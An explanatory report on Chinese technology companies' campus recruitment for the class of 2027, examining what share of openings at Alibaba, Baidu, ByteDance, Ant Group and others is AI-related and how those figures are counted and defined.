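# AI jobs in Chinese tech companies' graduate recruitment for 2027

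## How do Chinese tech companies recruit graduates?

In July and August 2026, several of China's largest technology companies began recruiting students who will graduate in 2027. Positions related to artificial intelligence (AI) made up about 80% of the openings at Alibaba and more than 90% at Baidu, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt as industry shifts* (2026).

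These drives are a form of campus recruitment, the organised hiring of students before or soon after they graduate. Chinese employers run it separately from the hiring of experienced staff, with its own calendar and entry rules. Most students get only one or two chances to take part.

### The companies and their technology

The employers range from conglomerates with many businesses to a single AI developer:

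- Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group whose units recruit side by side. Alibaba Cloud rents computing capacity to other businesses, Taobao and Tmall Group runs the main Chinese shopping platforms, and T-Head designs chips. Qwen is the name of Alibaba's AI models and of the units that turn them into products.
- Baidu runs a search engine and develops AI systems, including ones for self-driving cars.
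- ByteDance is the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It also runs the chatbot Doubao, and its Seed team trains its AI models.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large video-games business.
- JD.com is an online retailer with its own logistics and healthcare arms.
- Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay.
- DeepSeek is a much smaller AI developer in Hangzhou. It became famous abroad in early 2025 with a model that anyone could download.

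Some technical terms recur in the companies' job advertisements. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions or write computer code. A multimodal model also handles images, sound or video. During training, the stage at which a model learns, computers run through examples and adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions improve. Training requires computing power, the capacity of specialised chips to carry out calculations, and so does each use of the finished model. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and uses tools, such as a web browser, to complete a task. It could book a flight for a user, for example, as well as answer questions about flights as a chatbot does.

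### The recruitment year

Students who want a job at one of the big tech companies often apply for a summer internship there more than a year before they graduate. Alibaba opened its internship recruitment for the class of 2027 in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba kicks off 2027 intern recruitment with heavy focus on AI* (2026). ByteDance began earlier that month and was looking for more than 7,000 interns worldwide. Tencent advertised over 10,000 internships in 2026, for students graduating between September 2026 and December 2027.

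Companies hire some graduates through internship conversion, which means offering a full-time job to a student who has interned there. Before its 2026 interns started, ByteDance expected to convert more than half of them, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance launches largest-ever intern recruitment as AI fuels growth* (2026). If that forecast held for all 7,000 interns, more than 3,500 would move into permanent jobs, and other students could not compete for those jobs in the autumn.

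Autumn recruitment is the main season for full-time graduate jobs. It has more and better openings than the rest of the year, according to the University of Edinburgh's student guide *Understanding the Chinese job market*. The Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中科院物理所) told its class of 2026 that employers post 75% of their jobs during this season. The traditional peak is September and October, which Chinese job-seekers call "golden September, silver October". Technology companies now start recruiting in midsummer as they compete for AI graduates, according to the Yicai article *大厂AI人才争夺战* (陈, 2026).

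A smaller round follows in spring, roughly from March to May. Employers use it to fill leftover places, and students without an offer can try again, but many employers skip it. The recruitment platform Nowcoder collected 808 usable responses from the employers' side in 2026, and 69.8% of the companies were hiring that spring, up from 56.5% in 2024, according to 今日热点网's *牛客发布2026春季校园招聘白皮书* (2026).

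### From application to offer

Students apply through an online form or a referral from someone inside the company. Many employers limit the number of applications. Longcheer, which makes phones and other devices for better-known brands, lets each student apply for three positions and asks them to list their favourite first. ByteDance has been less strict. In a 2021 recruiting note, *校招提前批文档*, one of its teams told students that they could apply to several departments but interview with only one at a time. A rejection by one department did not count against them at the next.

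Companies then screen and test applicants. The computer maker Lenovo (联想) described its procedure for the class of 2025. The department with the vacancy read the résumés, so waiting times varied by department. When a résumé passed, the system automatically sent the candidate a test to finish within three days. Everyone took a general ability test, and candidates for technical jobs also took a technical one. Lenovo kept old scores, so students who had taken the tests before did not have to repeat them. Longcheer gives its tests earlier and wants applicants to complete them within five days of applying.

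The hiring department then interviews the remaining candidates, usually over several rounds. Interviews for software jobs have long centred on programming and basic computer science, and in 2021 the ByteDance team told applicants to prepare for both. In 2026, JD.com began requiring candidates for some jobs to take either an online written test or an interview with an AI system after the résumé check and an assessment, according to the Beijing Daily article *2027届大学生就业实践成硬通货* (2026).

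Successful candidates receive an offer, which at Longcheer comes about a week after the interview. Chinese graduates then usually sign a three-party agreement with the employer and the university. The agreement records which employer the student will join and often sets a penalty for backing out. At the Institute of Physics, students have to submit the details of an offer before they can collect the agreement form.

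The recruitment timetable varies by employer. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Autumn recruitment guide* (2026), written for international students, lists applications from September to November, tests and interviews in November and December, and offers between December and February. The technology company Longcheer's timetable for the class of 2027 has tests starting in August and interviews in mid-September. A student who follows the guide could therefore still be applying after Longcheer has begun interviewing.

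### Headcount and special programmes

Applying late carries a risk because each team has approval to hire only a set number of people, which Chinese recruiters call "HC", short for the English word "headcount". One job title on a recruitment site may cover a single vacancy or several dozen, so applicants cannot tell the headcount from the title. Headcount is also separate from the recruitment budget. Nowcoder found that headcount recovered clearly faster than recruitment budgets in spring 2026.

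The ByteDance team warned students in 2021 that popular jobs had limited headcount and would close once filled, so it advised against delaying an application to practise more. At that time, ByteDance ran an early batch before its formal autumn round. Early applicants faced less competition and avoided the written test required in the formal round. The team said the hiring standard was the same in both, but that in previous years most "SP" offers (recruiters' term for offers with better-than-standard terms) had gone out in the early batch.

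Competition also varies widely between jobs at the same company. When Tencent opened its 2026 campus recruitment, several types of app and game development job had many vacancies and relatively few applicants, as 李 (2025) reported for the news site Huanqiu. Tencent's recruiters promised to review progress every month and publish a list of the most sought-after jobs, so that students could switch to jobs with fewer applicants.

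Besides their general recruitment, the big companies run special talent programmes, which take far fewer people and look for a particular kind of candidate. In April 2026, ByteDance's Seed team set out to hire about 100 members of the class of 2027. Candidates were asked for deep technical insight into some area of large language models and a notable piece of work that demonstrated it, according to *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026). Tencent's comparable programme for AI specialists, the Qingyun plan, opened in June 2025, two months before the company's general recruitment. Tencent also announced a separate traineeship for AI product managers, who decide what an AI product should do and for whom.

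ByteDance opened an "early-bird channel" for AI product managers in July 2026, and 陈 reported that applying through it did not use up any of a student's chances in the formal round. The fastest candidates could receive an offer within two days.

### Fresh-graduate status

Campus recruitment is open only to people the employer counts as fresh graduates (*yingjie*, 应届). Private technology companies mostly define these by a range of graduation dates in the recruitment notice, and the range varies by company. ByteDance's class of 2027 covers people graduating between September 2026 and August 2027, according to Yicai Global (2026), while Alibaba and several others count from November 2026 to October 2027. Tencent's 2026 drive had a wider range, accepting anyone graduating between January 2025 and December 2026. With a two-year range, a student who is rejected one autumn can apply again the next.

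Government bodies and state-owned companies, which are the main alternative to a technology job for many students, apply fresh-graduate status more formally. The central government planned to hire 35,700 people through its 2027 civil service examination, including 24,600 at lower-level offices that recruit mainly fresh graduates, according to the Beijing News guide *六个问题带你读懂国考招录政策* (新京报, 2026). People who graduated in 2025 or 2026 can still count as fresh graduates in that examination if they have not yet taken a job and their personal file and household registration remain with the university or a public employment agency.

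Some public bodies and companies reserve each calendar year's hiring quota for that year's graduates, so the date on a graduation certificate can decide who is eligible. Peking University added a November 2026 graduation date for postgraduates who would otherwise finish in January 2027, and its *关于在校研究生申请2026年11月批次毕（结）业和学位授予的相关工作通知* (2026) told them to choose carefully. Students who choose January may lose access to the 2026 quotas, while those who choose November have to ask each employer whether they qualify for the 2027 ones. The choice doesn't affect eligibility for ByteDance's class of 2027, which covers both dates.

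The consequences of losing fresh-graduate status became a public issue in August 2026. Xingyu, a large maker of car lights, had hired 440 graduates of the class of 2026 and ended the contracts of 107 of them. Several said that about a month after they started, the company began pressing them to either leave or move to the assembly line. In *优化毕业生就业支持措施，适当淡化“应届”身份*, a Southern Metropolis Daily editorial, 陈邹 and 张 (2026) wrote that the spring recruitment round was over, and that these graduates had too little experience to compete for ordinary vacancies and no longer qualified for campus recruitment with the class of 2027.

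Some students delay graduation to avoid that position. The editorial cites a China Youth Daily survey in which 42.8% of students gave keeping fresh-graduate status as the only reason for delaying graduation. Others ask an employer not to pay their social insurance, because a record of contributions can show that they have already worked. Beijing, Hubei, Sichuan, Xinjiang and other places have told employers to stop using past work or insurance payments to decide who counts as a fresh graduate. This helps people who took a job and lost it, but it does not change the graduation dates in a company's recruitment notice.

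### University labels

Chinese job advertisements and recruitment statistics often sort candidates by university, using labels from old government funding programmes. Project 211 began in 1995 and supported just over 100 universities. Project 985, named after May 1998, concentrated money on 39 of them, so an employer that asks for "985" graduates is far more selective than one that asks for "211". The C9 League is an alliance of nine of those 39, including Peking University and Tsinghua University. The government has since replaced both projects with the Double First-Class scheme, but recruiters and students still use the old names.

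For the class of 2027, the Education Ministry has forbidden local authorities and universities to publish job notices that restrict applicants by university. The full instructions appear in 中国教育报's *全力做好2027届高校毕业生就业工作！教育部通知来了* (2026). The ban covers the wording of notices, but recruiters can still see on a résumé where an applicant studied. Nowcoder reported in June 2026 that employers' demand was concentrating on candidates with higher degrees and from leading universities.

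## What did the companies announce for the class of 2027?

Between early July and mid-August 2026, ten large Chinese technology companies opened recruitment for the class of 2027. The press grouped DeepSeek with them, although it had begun a broader hiring drive in late June. Only Alibaba, Baidu and Ant Group published the percentage of their positions that they label as AI-related. ByteDance, Xiaomi (phones and cars) and Meituan (food delivery) published percentages that measure other things, but newspapers often printed them beside the AI figures.

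The figures come from the companies themselves, and most were published by Chinese media. National Business Daily's *蚂蚁、阿里、字节、京东、百度、哔哩哔哩等多家企业2027校园招聘正式启动* (2026) collected notices from six companies, including the video site Bilibili. The Beijing Daily article *“AI+X”复合人才受青睐* (2026) covered seven, including Xiaomi and the telecoms and phone maker Huawei. China Science Daily's *“鹅厂”选材新动向* (2026) described Tencent's recruitment drive in more detail, and Cover News's *大厂启动2027届校园招聘* (2026) did the same for Meituan's.

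News outlets also took figures from one another. Global Times credited the news site GMW.cn for Alibaba's percentage, China Youth Daily for Baidu's and Jiemian News for ByteDance's. Several articles with the same figure may therefore all rely on one company statement. None of these reports gives the number of vacancies that a percentage represents.

| Company | Opened in 2026 | Published share | What it is a share of | Source |
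|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late June | None | – | Beijing Daily |
| Baidu | 9 July | Over 90% AI-related | All openings | Global Times |
| Huawei | July | None | – | Beijing Daily |
| ByteDance | 3 August | Over 70% technology and product jobs | All openings | Global Times |
| JD.com | 3 August | None | – | National Business Daily |
| Bilibili | 3 August | None | – | National Business Daily |
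| Alibaba | 5 August | 80% AI-related | All openings | 陈 |
| Ant Group | 10 August | Over 80% AI-related | Either all jobs or technical jobs (the wording is ambiguous) | National Business Daily |
| Tencent | 11 August | None | – | China Science Daily |
| Xiaomi | August | 70% product and R&D jobs | All openings | Beijing Daily |
| Meituan | 17 August | Over 80% asking for AI skills | Job descriptions | Cover News |

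### Alibaba

Alibaba's recruitment website carried a notice dated 4 August, according to National Business Daily, and applications opened the next day. That afternoon, 时代财经's *AI人才争夺升温！阿里2027届校招AI岗位占80%，瞄准AI复合型人才* (2026) reported that AI jobs made up 80% of the graduate openings. Most later reports gave the same figure, though Global Times began its article with "more than 80 percent" before giving 80% further down. The August figure is separate from the one for Alibaba's internship drive in March, when CnTechPost reported that over 80% of openings were directly related to AI.

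Accounts of the scope of Alibaba's recruitment differ more. Global Times, citing the company's recruitment website, counted 13 business groups and companies and more than ten job categories. 时代财经, 陈 and Beijing Daily all gave 16 groups and companies and eight categories. Global Times gave these figures too, three weeks after its earlier report, in Du (2026), *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*. The website might have shown fewer units than a press statement because some had not yet posted their jobs, but none of the articles explains the difference. More sources give 16 units, although they probably drew on the same announcement.

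Some of Alibaba's recruiting units were only weeks old. Alibaba had created one, Token Foundry, on 8 June by merging the division behind its Tongyi language models with a research unit, Future Life Lab. Another, Qwen Office, released its product, an AI agent for businesses, the same week recruitment opened. Alibaba had decided only in July to combine three earlier products into this agent. Both units recruited under their own names alongside long-established units such as Alibaba Cloud and the mapping service Amap. 陈 reported that Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer T-Head also advertised many chip-related jobs.

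Taobao and Tmall Group had a higher share of AI roles than Alibaba as a whole. 陈 reported that the group described every role in its recruitment drive as AI, and that more than 90% were AI technology jobs. These included engineers who build AI applications and others who improve AI agents. The rest had titles such as AI visual designer, AI experience designer and AI business analyst. If Alibaba counted AI jobs the same way in every unit, the share across its other units must have been below 80%, because Taobao and Tmall's 100% raises the average.

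The eight categories also include games and operations, according to ITBear's *阿里启动2027届校招* (2026), and the jobs are in cities such as Hangzhou, Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle. Alibaba said it particularly wanted "multidisciplinary AI talent", meaning people who can apply AI to a specific field of business. Its chief people officer, Jiang Fang, described the ideal recruits as young people of good character who cooperate, keep learning and embrace change.

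### Baidu

Baidu opened its recruitment drive on 9 July, almost four weeks before Alibaba, and has the highest published share of AI jobs in the group. More than 90% of its openings are AI-related, according to China Youth Daily figures that Global Times relayed. The openings cover language models, AI agents, multimodal systems, self-driving cars, and AI infrastructure (the hardware and software that models run on).

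According to the same report, Baidu listed 74 positions across technology, product, services for government and business customers, sales, and corporate functions. If the 90% refers to these listings, at least 67 of them are AI-related. The report does not make clear whether Baidu counted listings or vacancies. The two shares could be very different, because one listing can cover dozens of vacancies.

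In March, Baidu offered more than 5,000 internships to the class of 2027, with over 90% of the roles closely tied to AI, according to CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026). In June, it opened recruitment for AIDU, its special talent programme, according to ITBear's *百度AIDU计划2027届招聘启幕，为学子铺就教育新征程与职业新机遇* (2026).

### ByteDance

ByteDance opened its main graduate recruitment drive on 3 August. More than 70% of the openings are in technology and product. That figure doesn't measure the share of AI jobs, because it includes ordinary software and product jobs and leaves out AI work in design, operations or sales. National Business Daily reported that the share of AI jobs had risen substantially but gave no number.

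ByteDance's vacancies for product jobs rose 20% from the previous year, and more than half of them are for AI products, according to 上观新闻's *字节跳动启动2027届校园招聘，持续加码AI人才* (2026). The company did not say how the 70% divides between technology and product jobs, so the overall AI share cannot be calculated from these numbers either.

For technical jobs, ByteDance increased its demand for algorithm roles, in which people design, train or improve machine-learning models. It also advertised for the first time for AI agent developers and AI full-stack engineers, who build complete applications, from the screen the user sees to the servers behind it. The other job categories range from marketing and support to game design. On its WeChat recruitment account, ByteDance told applicants that every part of the business now had many AI-related jobs, and that people who naturally think in terms of AI would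 have an advantage.

Each applicant can apply twice in 2026 and twice more from 1 January 2027. Jobs close once filled, so fewer may be open for the second pair of applications.

### Ant Group and Tencent

National Business Daily reported that technical jobs made up 80% of the jobs Ant Group announced on 10 August. It added "over 80% AI-related jobs", without making clear whether that share was of all the jobs or only the technical ones.

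In Ant's spring recruitment notice in March, technical roles were 85% of the total, and over 70% of those roles were directly related to AI, CnTechPost reported. AI technology jobs were therefore about 60% of all jobs, before counting any AI jobs outside technology. If Ant used the same method in August, AI technology jobs would make up at least 64% of all openings. If the August AI share instead refers to all openings, it would be above 80% of them and would have to include some non-technical jobs. Companies can label jobs that way, as Taobao and Tmall do with their AI designers, so the spring notice alone is not enough to tell which reading is correct.

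Tencent opened its graduate recruitment on 11 August and did not publish the share of AI jobs. It advertised technology, product, design, marketing and corporate jobs. China Science Daily listed new titles in the first three groups, including agent development engineer, AI product manager and a role creating art with AI. Tencent also said the boundaries between technical, product and design jobs were blurring.

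Tencent accepts anyone who graduates between January 2026 and December 2027. A student who finished in June 2026 could therefore apply to Tencent, but graduated too early for the recruitment drives at Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan. Tencent's Qingyun programme uses the same two-year window. The programme opened on 15 July in six fields, including language models, AI agents and AI infrastructure, according to Yicai's *争抢AI人才，腾讯校招实习生有机会享受正式员工薪资待遇* (2026).

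### The other companies

JD.com also opened recruitment on 3 August, and its notice is the least focused on AI. It covers jobs in retail procurement, logistics, technology, product, operations and design, and gives no figure for the share of AI jobs. In June, a JD.com recruitment official said that AI agents and Chinese language models were changing whom the company hired. According to Global Times, the official said that JD.com was still recruiting model researchers while expanding its hiring for AI infrastructure, agent development and scheduling computing resources.

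Bilibili opened all types of job to graduates on the same day. It also began a separate programme for top young AI specialists, from undergraduates to doctoral students.

Xiaomi's demand for AI-related positions rose by more than 50%, according to Beijing Daily, although the headline of ITBear's *小米启动2027届全球校园招聘，AI相关岗位需求提升50%* (2026) gives 50%. Without the starting number, the increase doesn't show what share of Xiaomi's recruitment is for AI jobs. Beijing Daily also wrote that product and R&D jobs together made up 70% of demand, while Du attributed the whole 70% to R&D.

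More than 80% of Meituan's job descriptions ask for some AI-related ability. That could include a sales or retail job if the applicant has to use AI tools, so the figure does not measure the same thing as Alibaba's similar one. Meituan advertised over 100 kinds of role in ten categories and said that more than ten of the roles were new "AI-native" jobs, such as AI product manager and intelligent business analyst. The AI share of over 60% that the Cover News article gives for Alibaba is for the class of 2026.

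In July, Huawei posted jobs for new graduates in AI models, AI applications, and AI security and privacy. DeepSeek's notice covered seven groups of jobs, including algorithms, product, data engineering and corporate functions. It highlighted jobs for engineers to work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and on the computing clusters that run it. Du reported that DeepSeek planned to at least double the size of every department. The articles give no graduation dates for DeepSeek's recruitment drive, which may also have been open to experienced staff.

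### An earlier calendar

Every company in the table had opened recruitment by 17 August, ahead of the traditional September start. The specialist programmes began even earlier, with ByteDance's Seed team starting in April and Baidu's AIDU in June.

ByteDance also began recruiting early for one ordinary job, AI product manager. It opened applications through its early-bird channel on 13 July, three weeks before its main drive. Candidates attended closed-door, in-person interviews from mid-July, according to Beijing Daily. Tencent began taking applications for Qingyun on 15 July, almost four weeks before its general recruitment.

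Beijing Daily, like 陈, linked the early start to competition for AI graduates, but August openings were not new in 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan, JD.com and Xiaomi had all begun recruiting the class of 2026 by 8 August 2025, according to the Cover News article. Tencent and Meituan therefore opened slightly later in 2026 than in 2025. Qingyun also opened later, in July instead of June. At these companies, much of the shift from September to August had already happened by 2025, and the 2026 dates do not show that the industry as a whole moved any earlier.

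An early opening can still lead to early offers. 上观新闻 reported that in previous years ByteDance took an average of 18 days, and as few as three, from application to offer for candidates who met its standard. At the average pace, a successful candidate who applied on 3 August 2026 would have had an offer by 21 August, before the traditional season began.

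## What counts as an AI-related position?

Press reports on recruitment at Alibaba, Baidu and Ant Group give percentages for AI-related positions but do not define the term. The companies may explain it on their Chinese recruitment sites or follow an internal rule. Without a common definition, Alibaba's 80% and Baidu's 90% may not cover the same kinds of job.

Some reports name jobs that a company included. Alibaba's international e-commerce arm put its AI share at 80% in April 2025 and counted product managers as well as engineers, according to TechNode's *New Alibaba talent program lets top AI recruits choose their own teams* (2025). Internet Info Agency (2026) listed large-model algorithms, multimodal technology and autonomous driving as examples from Baidu's March 2026 internship drive. These are all technical, but Baidu may have counted other jobs too.

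Governments can define AI jobs more broadly. In November 2024, Shenzhen's human resources bureau drafted a list of senior jobs that the city's AI industry struggled to fill. The list included specialists in large-model algorithms and people who design computer chips or check those designs for errors. Alibaba advertised many chip jobs for the class of 2027, so its 80% figure would depend partly on whether it counted them as AI jobs.

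The advertised jobs fall into three groups: building models, building systems and products on top of models, and using AI in other work. The recruitment platform Maimai (脉脉) introduced similar labels for candidates in August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *脉脉上线AI人才标签体系，企业可直接筛选三类AI人才* (2026). Maimai's founder, Lin Fan, said that companies rely more on outside hiring for model specialists and application developers, but can train existing staff to use AI in business work.

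### Building models

This group consists of algorithm roles. Baidu's *2027 AIDU Large Language Model Algorithm Engineer* is an advertisement for one of them in the company's special talent programme. The engineer works on pre-training and on two later stages of training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

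The engineer also prepares training data and studies designs that reduce the cost of running a model. One design, mixture of experts, activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Another, latent attention, saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier text.

The engineer also helps adapt models for Baidu's search, speech, cloud-storage and document-editing services, and works on the software that spreads training across many machines. A job with "algorithm" in the title can therefore involve a good deal of ordinary engineering.

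Baidu's advertisement lists these duties but no required degree or experience. Maimai's data on campus jobs from January to May 2026 give a rough idea of what employers want for technical jobs in general. The requirements included experience with AI tools, a master's degree or doctorate, project work and open-source code much more often than university labels such as 985 and 211, according to 凤凰网科技's *脉脉发布校招数据* (2026).

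### Building systems and products on models

This group includes AI infrastructure engineers, agent developers, AI full-stack engineers and many AI product managers. Most of them work with models that someone else has trained.

On its English-language recruitment site, ByteDance advertised for 2027 graduates to join a team that runs machine-learning systems for recommendations and advertising. These systems help choose what people see on Douyin and the company's news and video apps. The team handles both training and inference (running a trained model to get a result). ByteDance was doing this kind of work long before the current demand for language models, so an AI infrastructure job is not necessarily a new kind of job.

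Another ByteDance team advertised for graduates to work on Volcano Ark, a platform where businesses and developers can use models and build agents. The team builds the software that runs agents, manages the computing resources they need and measures how well they perform. Both advertisements require recruits to start by the end of 2027.

Lenovo described an agent developer's work in more detail when it advertised a job in Tianjin in May 2026, outside campus recruitment. The developer writes the software that lets agents plan tasks, use tools and divide work among themselves. The developer also builds a memory system, which stores information about the user and retrieves relevant documents for the model. For example, if a user asks an agent to move a meeting, the model can plan the steps, but it needs the developer's code to open the calendar and look up when the user is normally free.

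*2027届实习-Ai产品经理*, a job-board summary that doesn't name the employer, describes an AI product manager internship for the class of 2027. The intern plans AI products and delivers new features, but also helps colleagues use AI in their daily work and turns their scattered experiments into products. The listed skills include language models, cloud platforms and tools for releasing software.

### Using AI in other work

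AI visual designers, AI business analysts and people in AI product operations apply AI to work that companies already did. Having "AI" in the title does not reliably identify these jobs. 陈 reported that Alibaba's advertisements for AI product operations and for overseas user operations both emphasised putting AI to practical use, although only the first has AI in its title.

An entry-level job advertised by the German engineering company Siemens shows what an AI business analyst might do. The analyst works in a business administration department in Shanghai, uses AI tools and automation to build reports and small applications, and takes each project from the first idea to delivery (Siemens, *Commercial Officer AI&Data Analyst*, 2026). Siemens wanted someone with technical ability who could also understand what the business needed.

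Creative jobs can require a portfolio. In *大厂校招狂卷AI，应届生懵了*, 陈丹, 王汉星, 王璐 and colleagues (2026) interviewed a Chinese literature student who had applied to the e-commerce company Pinduoduo for a job making videos with AI. The company's interviewer asked which models she used, how she organised her work and what she did when a model failed to produce what she wanted. She concluded that candidates for non-technical jobs don't always need to know how a model works, but do need to show finished videos, images and commercial projects.

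Some jobs are hard to place in a single group. The AI investor Guo Tao told 陈 that companies would increasingly want people with backgrounds in philosophy or law. These hires could work on a model's values, check its output against content rules or decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. A company could reasonably classify that work as model development, product work or legal compliance.

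### Job titles and vacancies

Even with an agreed definition, the AI share would depend on whether a company counts job titles or vacancies. Suppose a company advertises ten titles:

| | Titles | Vacancies per title | Total vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Other | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| AI share | 80% | – | 17% |

Eight of the ten titles are AI-related, but only 40 of the 240 vacancies are, so the company could truthfully publish an AI share of 80% by title or 17% by vacancy.

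Counting titles instead of vacancies can also understate a company's AI share. In 2024, Baidu planned to hire 235 people under the single title of machine learning and natural language processing engineer, nearly 8% of the roughly 3,000 graduates it wanted, according to TechNode's *Baidu to add 3000 new jobs for fresh graduates* (2024). Baidu's drive for the class of 2027 has 74 listings, so one title would make up only 1.4% of a count by title. If Baidu's largest titles are still in AI, such a count would understate the AI share of its vacancies.

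It is often unclear whether Chinese announcements count types of job or individual posts, because the word *gangwei* (岗位) can mean either. English reports have the same problem with "positions", "roles" and "openings". For example, *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (People's Daily, 2026) gives AI-related positions as a percentage of openings at Alibaba and Baidu but doesn't explain how either company counted them.

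It is unclear which measure Alibaba used for its 80%. When it opened internship recruitment in February 2025, it offered more than 3,000 *gangwei*, almost half of them AI-related, according to the news site Huanqiu. A total that large probably refers to vacancies. If Alibaba kept the same method, the 80% is also a share of vacancies, but no report on the 2027 drive gives a total to check this against.

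Baidu's measure is also unclear. Internet Info Agency reported that more than 90% of Baidu's 2027 internships were AI-related, out of over 5,000 positions, which would mean at least 4,500 AI internships. CnTechPost used "offers" for the 5,000 and "roles" for the percentage, so the percentage may not apply to the 5,000.

ByteDance probably counted vacancies. 陈 described ByteDance's figure for technology and product jobs as a share of "demand" (需求), a word recruiters normally use for the number of people they want. In March, ByteDance also published vacancy numbers for its internships, with more than 4,800 of over 7,000 places in research and development. Xiaomi probably counted vacancies too, since its figures also refer to demand.

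Meituan's 80% figure is a share of job descriptions. One description can apply to many vacancies, and Cover News reported that the company was hiring in dozens of cities. The share of recruits who will need AI skills could therefore be well above or below 80%.

Taobao and Tmall Group's share of AI-related positions is 100% whether counted by job title or by vacancy, so the figure depends only on how broadly the group defined AI.

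### Ant Group's technical jobs

Another problem is that the AI share of over 80% in Ant Group's August figures may apply only to technical jobs. If so, AI technical jobs were at least 64% of all openings (0.80 × 0.80).

The remaining 20% of openings were non-technical, and some of them may also have been AI-related, so Ant's overall AI share could be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. The calculation also assumes that Ant used the same unit for both percentages. If it counted technical jobs by vacancy and AI jobs by title, multiplying the percentages would be meaningless.

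If the AI share instead applies to all openings, non-technical jobs could account for at most 20 percentage points of it, so technical jobs must account for more than 60. On either reading, AI technical jobs made up over 60% of Ant's openings. The ambiguity matters more when comparing Ant with Alibaba, whose 80% covers all its openings, because Ant's comparable figure could be as low as 64%.

### Are companies relabelling ordinary jobs?

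A company can report a higher share of AI-related positions without changing anyone's work, either by adding "AI" to existing job titles or by counting jobs in which people only use AI tools. Some students and graduates believe that companies do both.

A software engineering student applying for agent jobs told 陈丹 and colleagues that companies count people who use AI as well as people who develop it, although the two are very different in recruitment. He thought an AI share of 70% or 80% was, if anything, low, because almost every job now involves AI in some way. Another interviewee's new product job at a large technology company had no firm AI requirement, but she still used AI to write reports and analyse data. A definition that included every job like hers would cover most office work.

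However, counting AI users does not explain most of the shares at Taobao and Tmall or at Ant. More than 90% of Taobao and Tmall's openings were AI technology jobs, which leaves less than 10% for designers, analysts and others. At Ant, over 60% were AI technical jobs. If relabelling accounts for much of these shares, the companies must have relabelled mainly software jobs.

In *AI毕业生的Offer*, 子墨, 小天 and Vinco (2026) interviewed a data science student who had interned at a large internet company. Recruiters had emphasised AI and interviewers had asked about it, but the work was ordinary back-end development, on the servers and databases behind an app. The student described the job as back-end work with an AI skin, and used AI agents to process data and write code faster.

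A student of AI who had done two internships at big tech companies gave 子墨 and colleagues a similar account. She distinguished algorithm work, which improves a model, from AI development, which turns a model into a usable product. She described her internship work, which was in development, as traditional back-end work with a little AI added. Some AI jobs fit this description, but we can't estimate how many from these two accounts, because both are based on internships and come from an article about graduates disappointed by the job market.

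Employers have a reason to use the AI label because it attracts applicants. In September 2026, the recruitment company 51job warned graduates about job advertisements that use the AI boom as bait, according to 澎湃新闻's *前程无忧：毕业生求职出现“AI反向背调”，警惕借“AI风口”设招聘陷阱* (2026). The warning is about recruitment traps and is not evidence that Alibaba or Baidu misdescribed their jobs.

The main argument against the relabelling claim is that the work has changed. Guo told 陈 that companies now want engineers who can prepare a model for use, connect it to tools and make it work in a business. Lenovo's agent developer, for example, has to build a memory system for agents and coordinate several of them, which a back-end job would not normally involve. Even if the students are right that their own work was mostly back-end development, other companies may have good reason to advertise agent jobs under a new title.

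Work outside software has changed too. The literature student whom 陈丹 and colleagues interviewed had interned at a marketing agency that worked for the cosmetics company L'Oréal. Staff used to contact dozens of people with small social-media followings, ask them to photograph products and then repeatedly request changes. Later, staff could put a product into an AI tool and generate the pictures. Colleagues working for the clothing company Uniqlo needed only nine photographs of a person to generate realistic mirror selfies. An "AI" title for that job would reflect a real change in the daily work.

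Employers still advertise some software jobs under their traditional titles. 凤凰网科技 reported that back-end and front-end development were both among the ten most common campus jobs on Maimai in the first five months of 2026. Those data cover many employers, though, and the largest companies may have changed their titles more than others.

A better test for relabelling would be to compare advertisements from the same team in 2025 and 2026 and see whether the title changed while the duties stayed the same. No one has published such a comparison for these companies. For now, the case for relabelling is strongest for AI development jobs that are mainly back-end work, and weakest for algorithm roles like Baidu's, where the recruit trains the models.

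## Did the companies add jobs or change the mix?

Alibaba and Baidu raised the AI share of their student recruitment between 2025 and 2026. Baidu also offered more internships, so it added places as well as changing the mix. Full-time jobs are harder to judge because the press coverage gives no total vacancies for the class of 2027 at Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance, although all three had given a total for an earlier class.

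The AI share of Alibaba's full-time graduate jobs rose from over 60% in 2025 to 80% in 2026, an increase of less than 20 percentage points. The AI share of internships was nearly 50% in 2025, so comparing that figure with the 2026 full-time share would overstate the increase at about 30 points.

### Internships

Alibaba opened its internship recruitment for the class of 2026 on 27 February 2025. Nearly half of the more than 3,000 places were AI-related, according to Bo (2025), in *阿里巴巴2026届春招启动 AI相关岗位占比近五成*. The share was about 65% at the mapping service Amap and over 80% at Alibaba Cloud. In March 2026, the share for the whole company was over 80%. CnTechPost reported that Alibaba had added seven new categories of AI-related positions, but did not give the total number of internships.

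In 2025, six Alibaba units opened recruitment first, including Alibaba Cloud and the model developer Tongyi Lab. Taobao and Tmall Group, the logistics company Cainiao and several others were due to follow. In 2026, 16 units recruited together. The 2025 figures may cover only the first six units, but that probably explains little of the rise. In June 2025, Jiang and Feng's *Baidu ramps up AI hiring as China faces talent crunch* still put the AI share of Alibaba's internships at only "more than half".

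Baidu is the only company with figures for both total internships and the share related to AI in two successive internship drives. In March 2025, it offered more than 3,000 summer internships, 87% of them in AI-related fields, according to China Daily (2025). A year later, it offered more than 5,000, the most in its history, and over 90% were AI-related, Internet Info Agency reported.

If both percentages refer to places, Baidu's AI internships rose from about 2,600 to at least 4,500, while its other internships went from about 390 to at most roughly 500. Nearly all the extra places were therefore in AI. The number of other places changed little, and would have fallen slightly if the 2026 AI share was above 92%.

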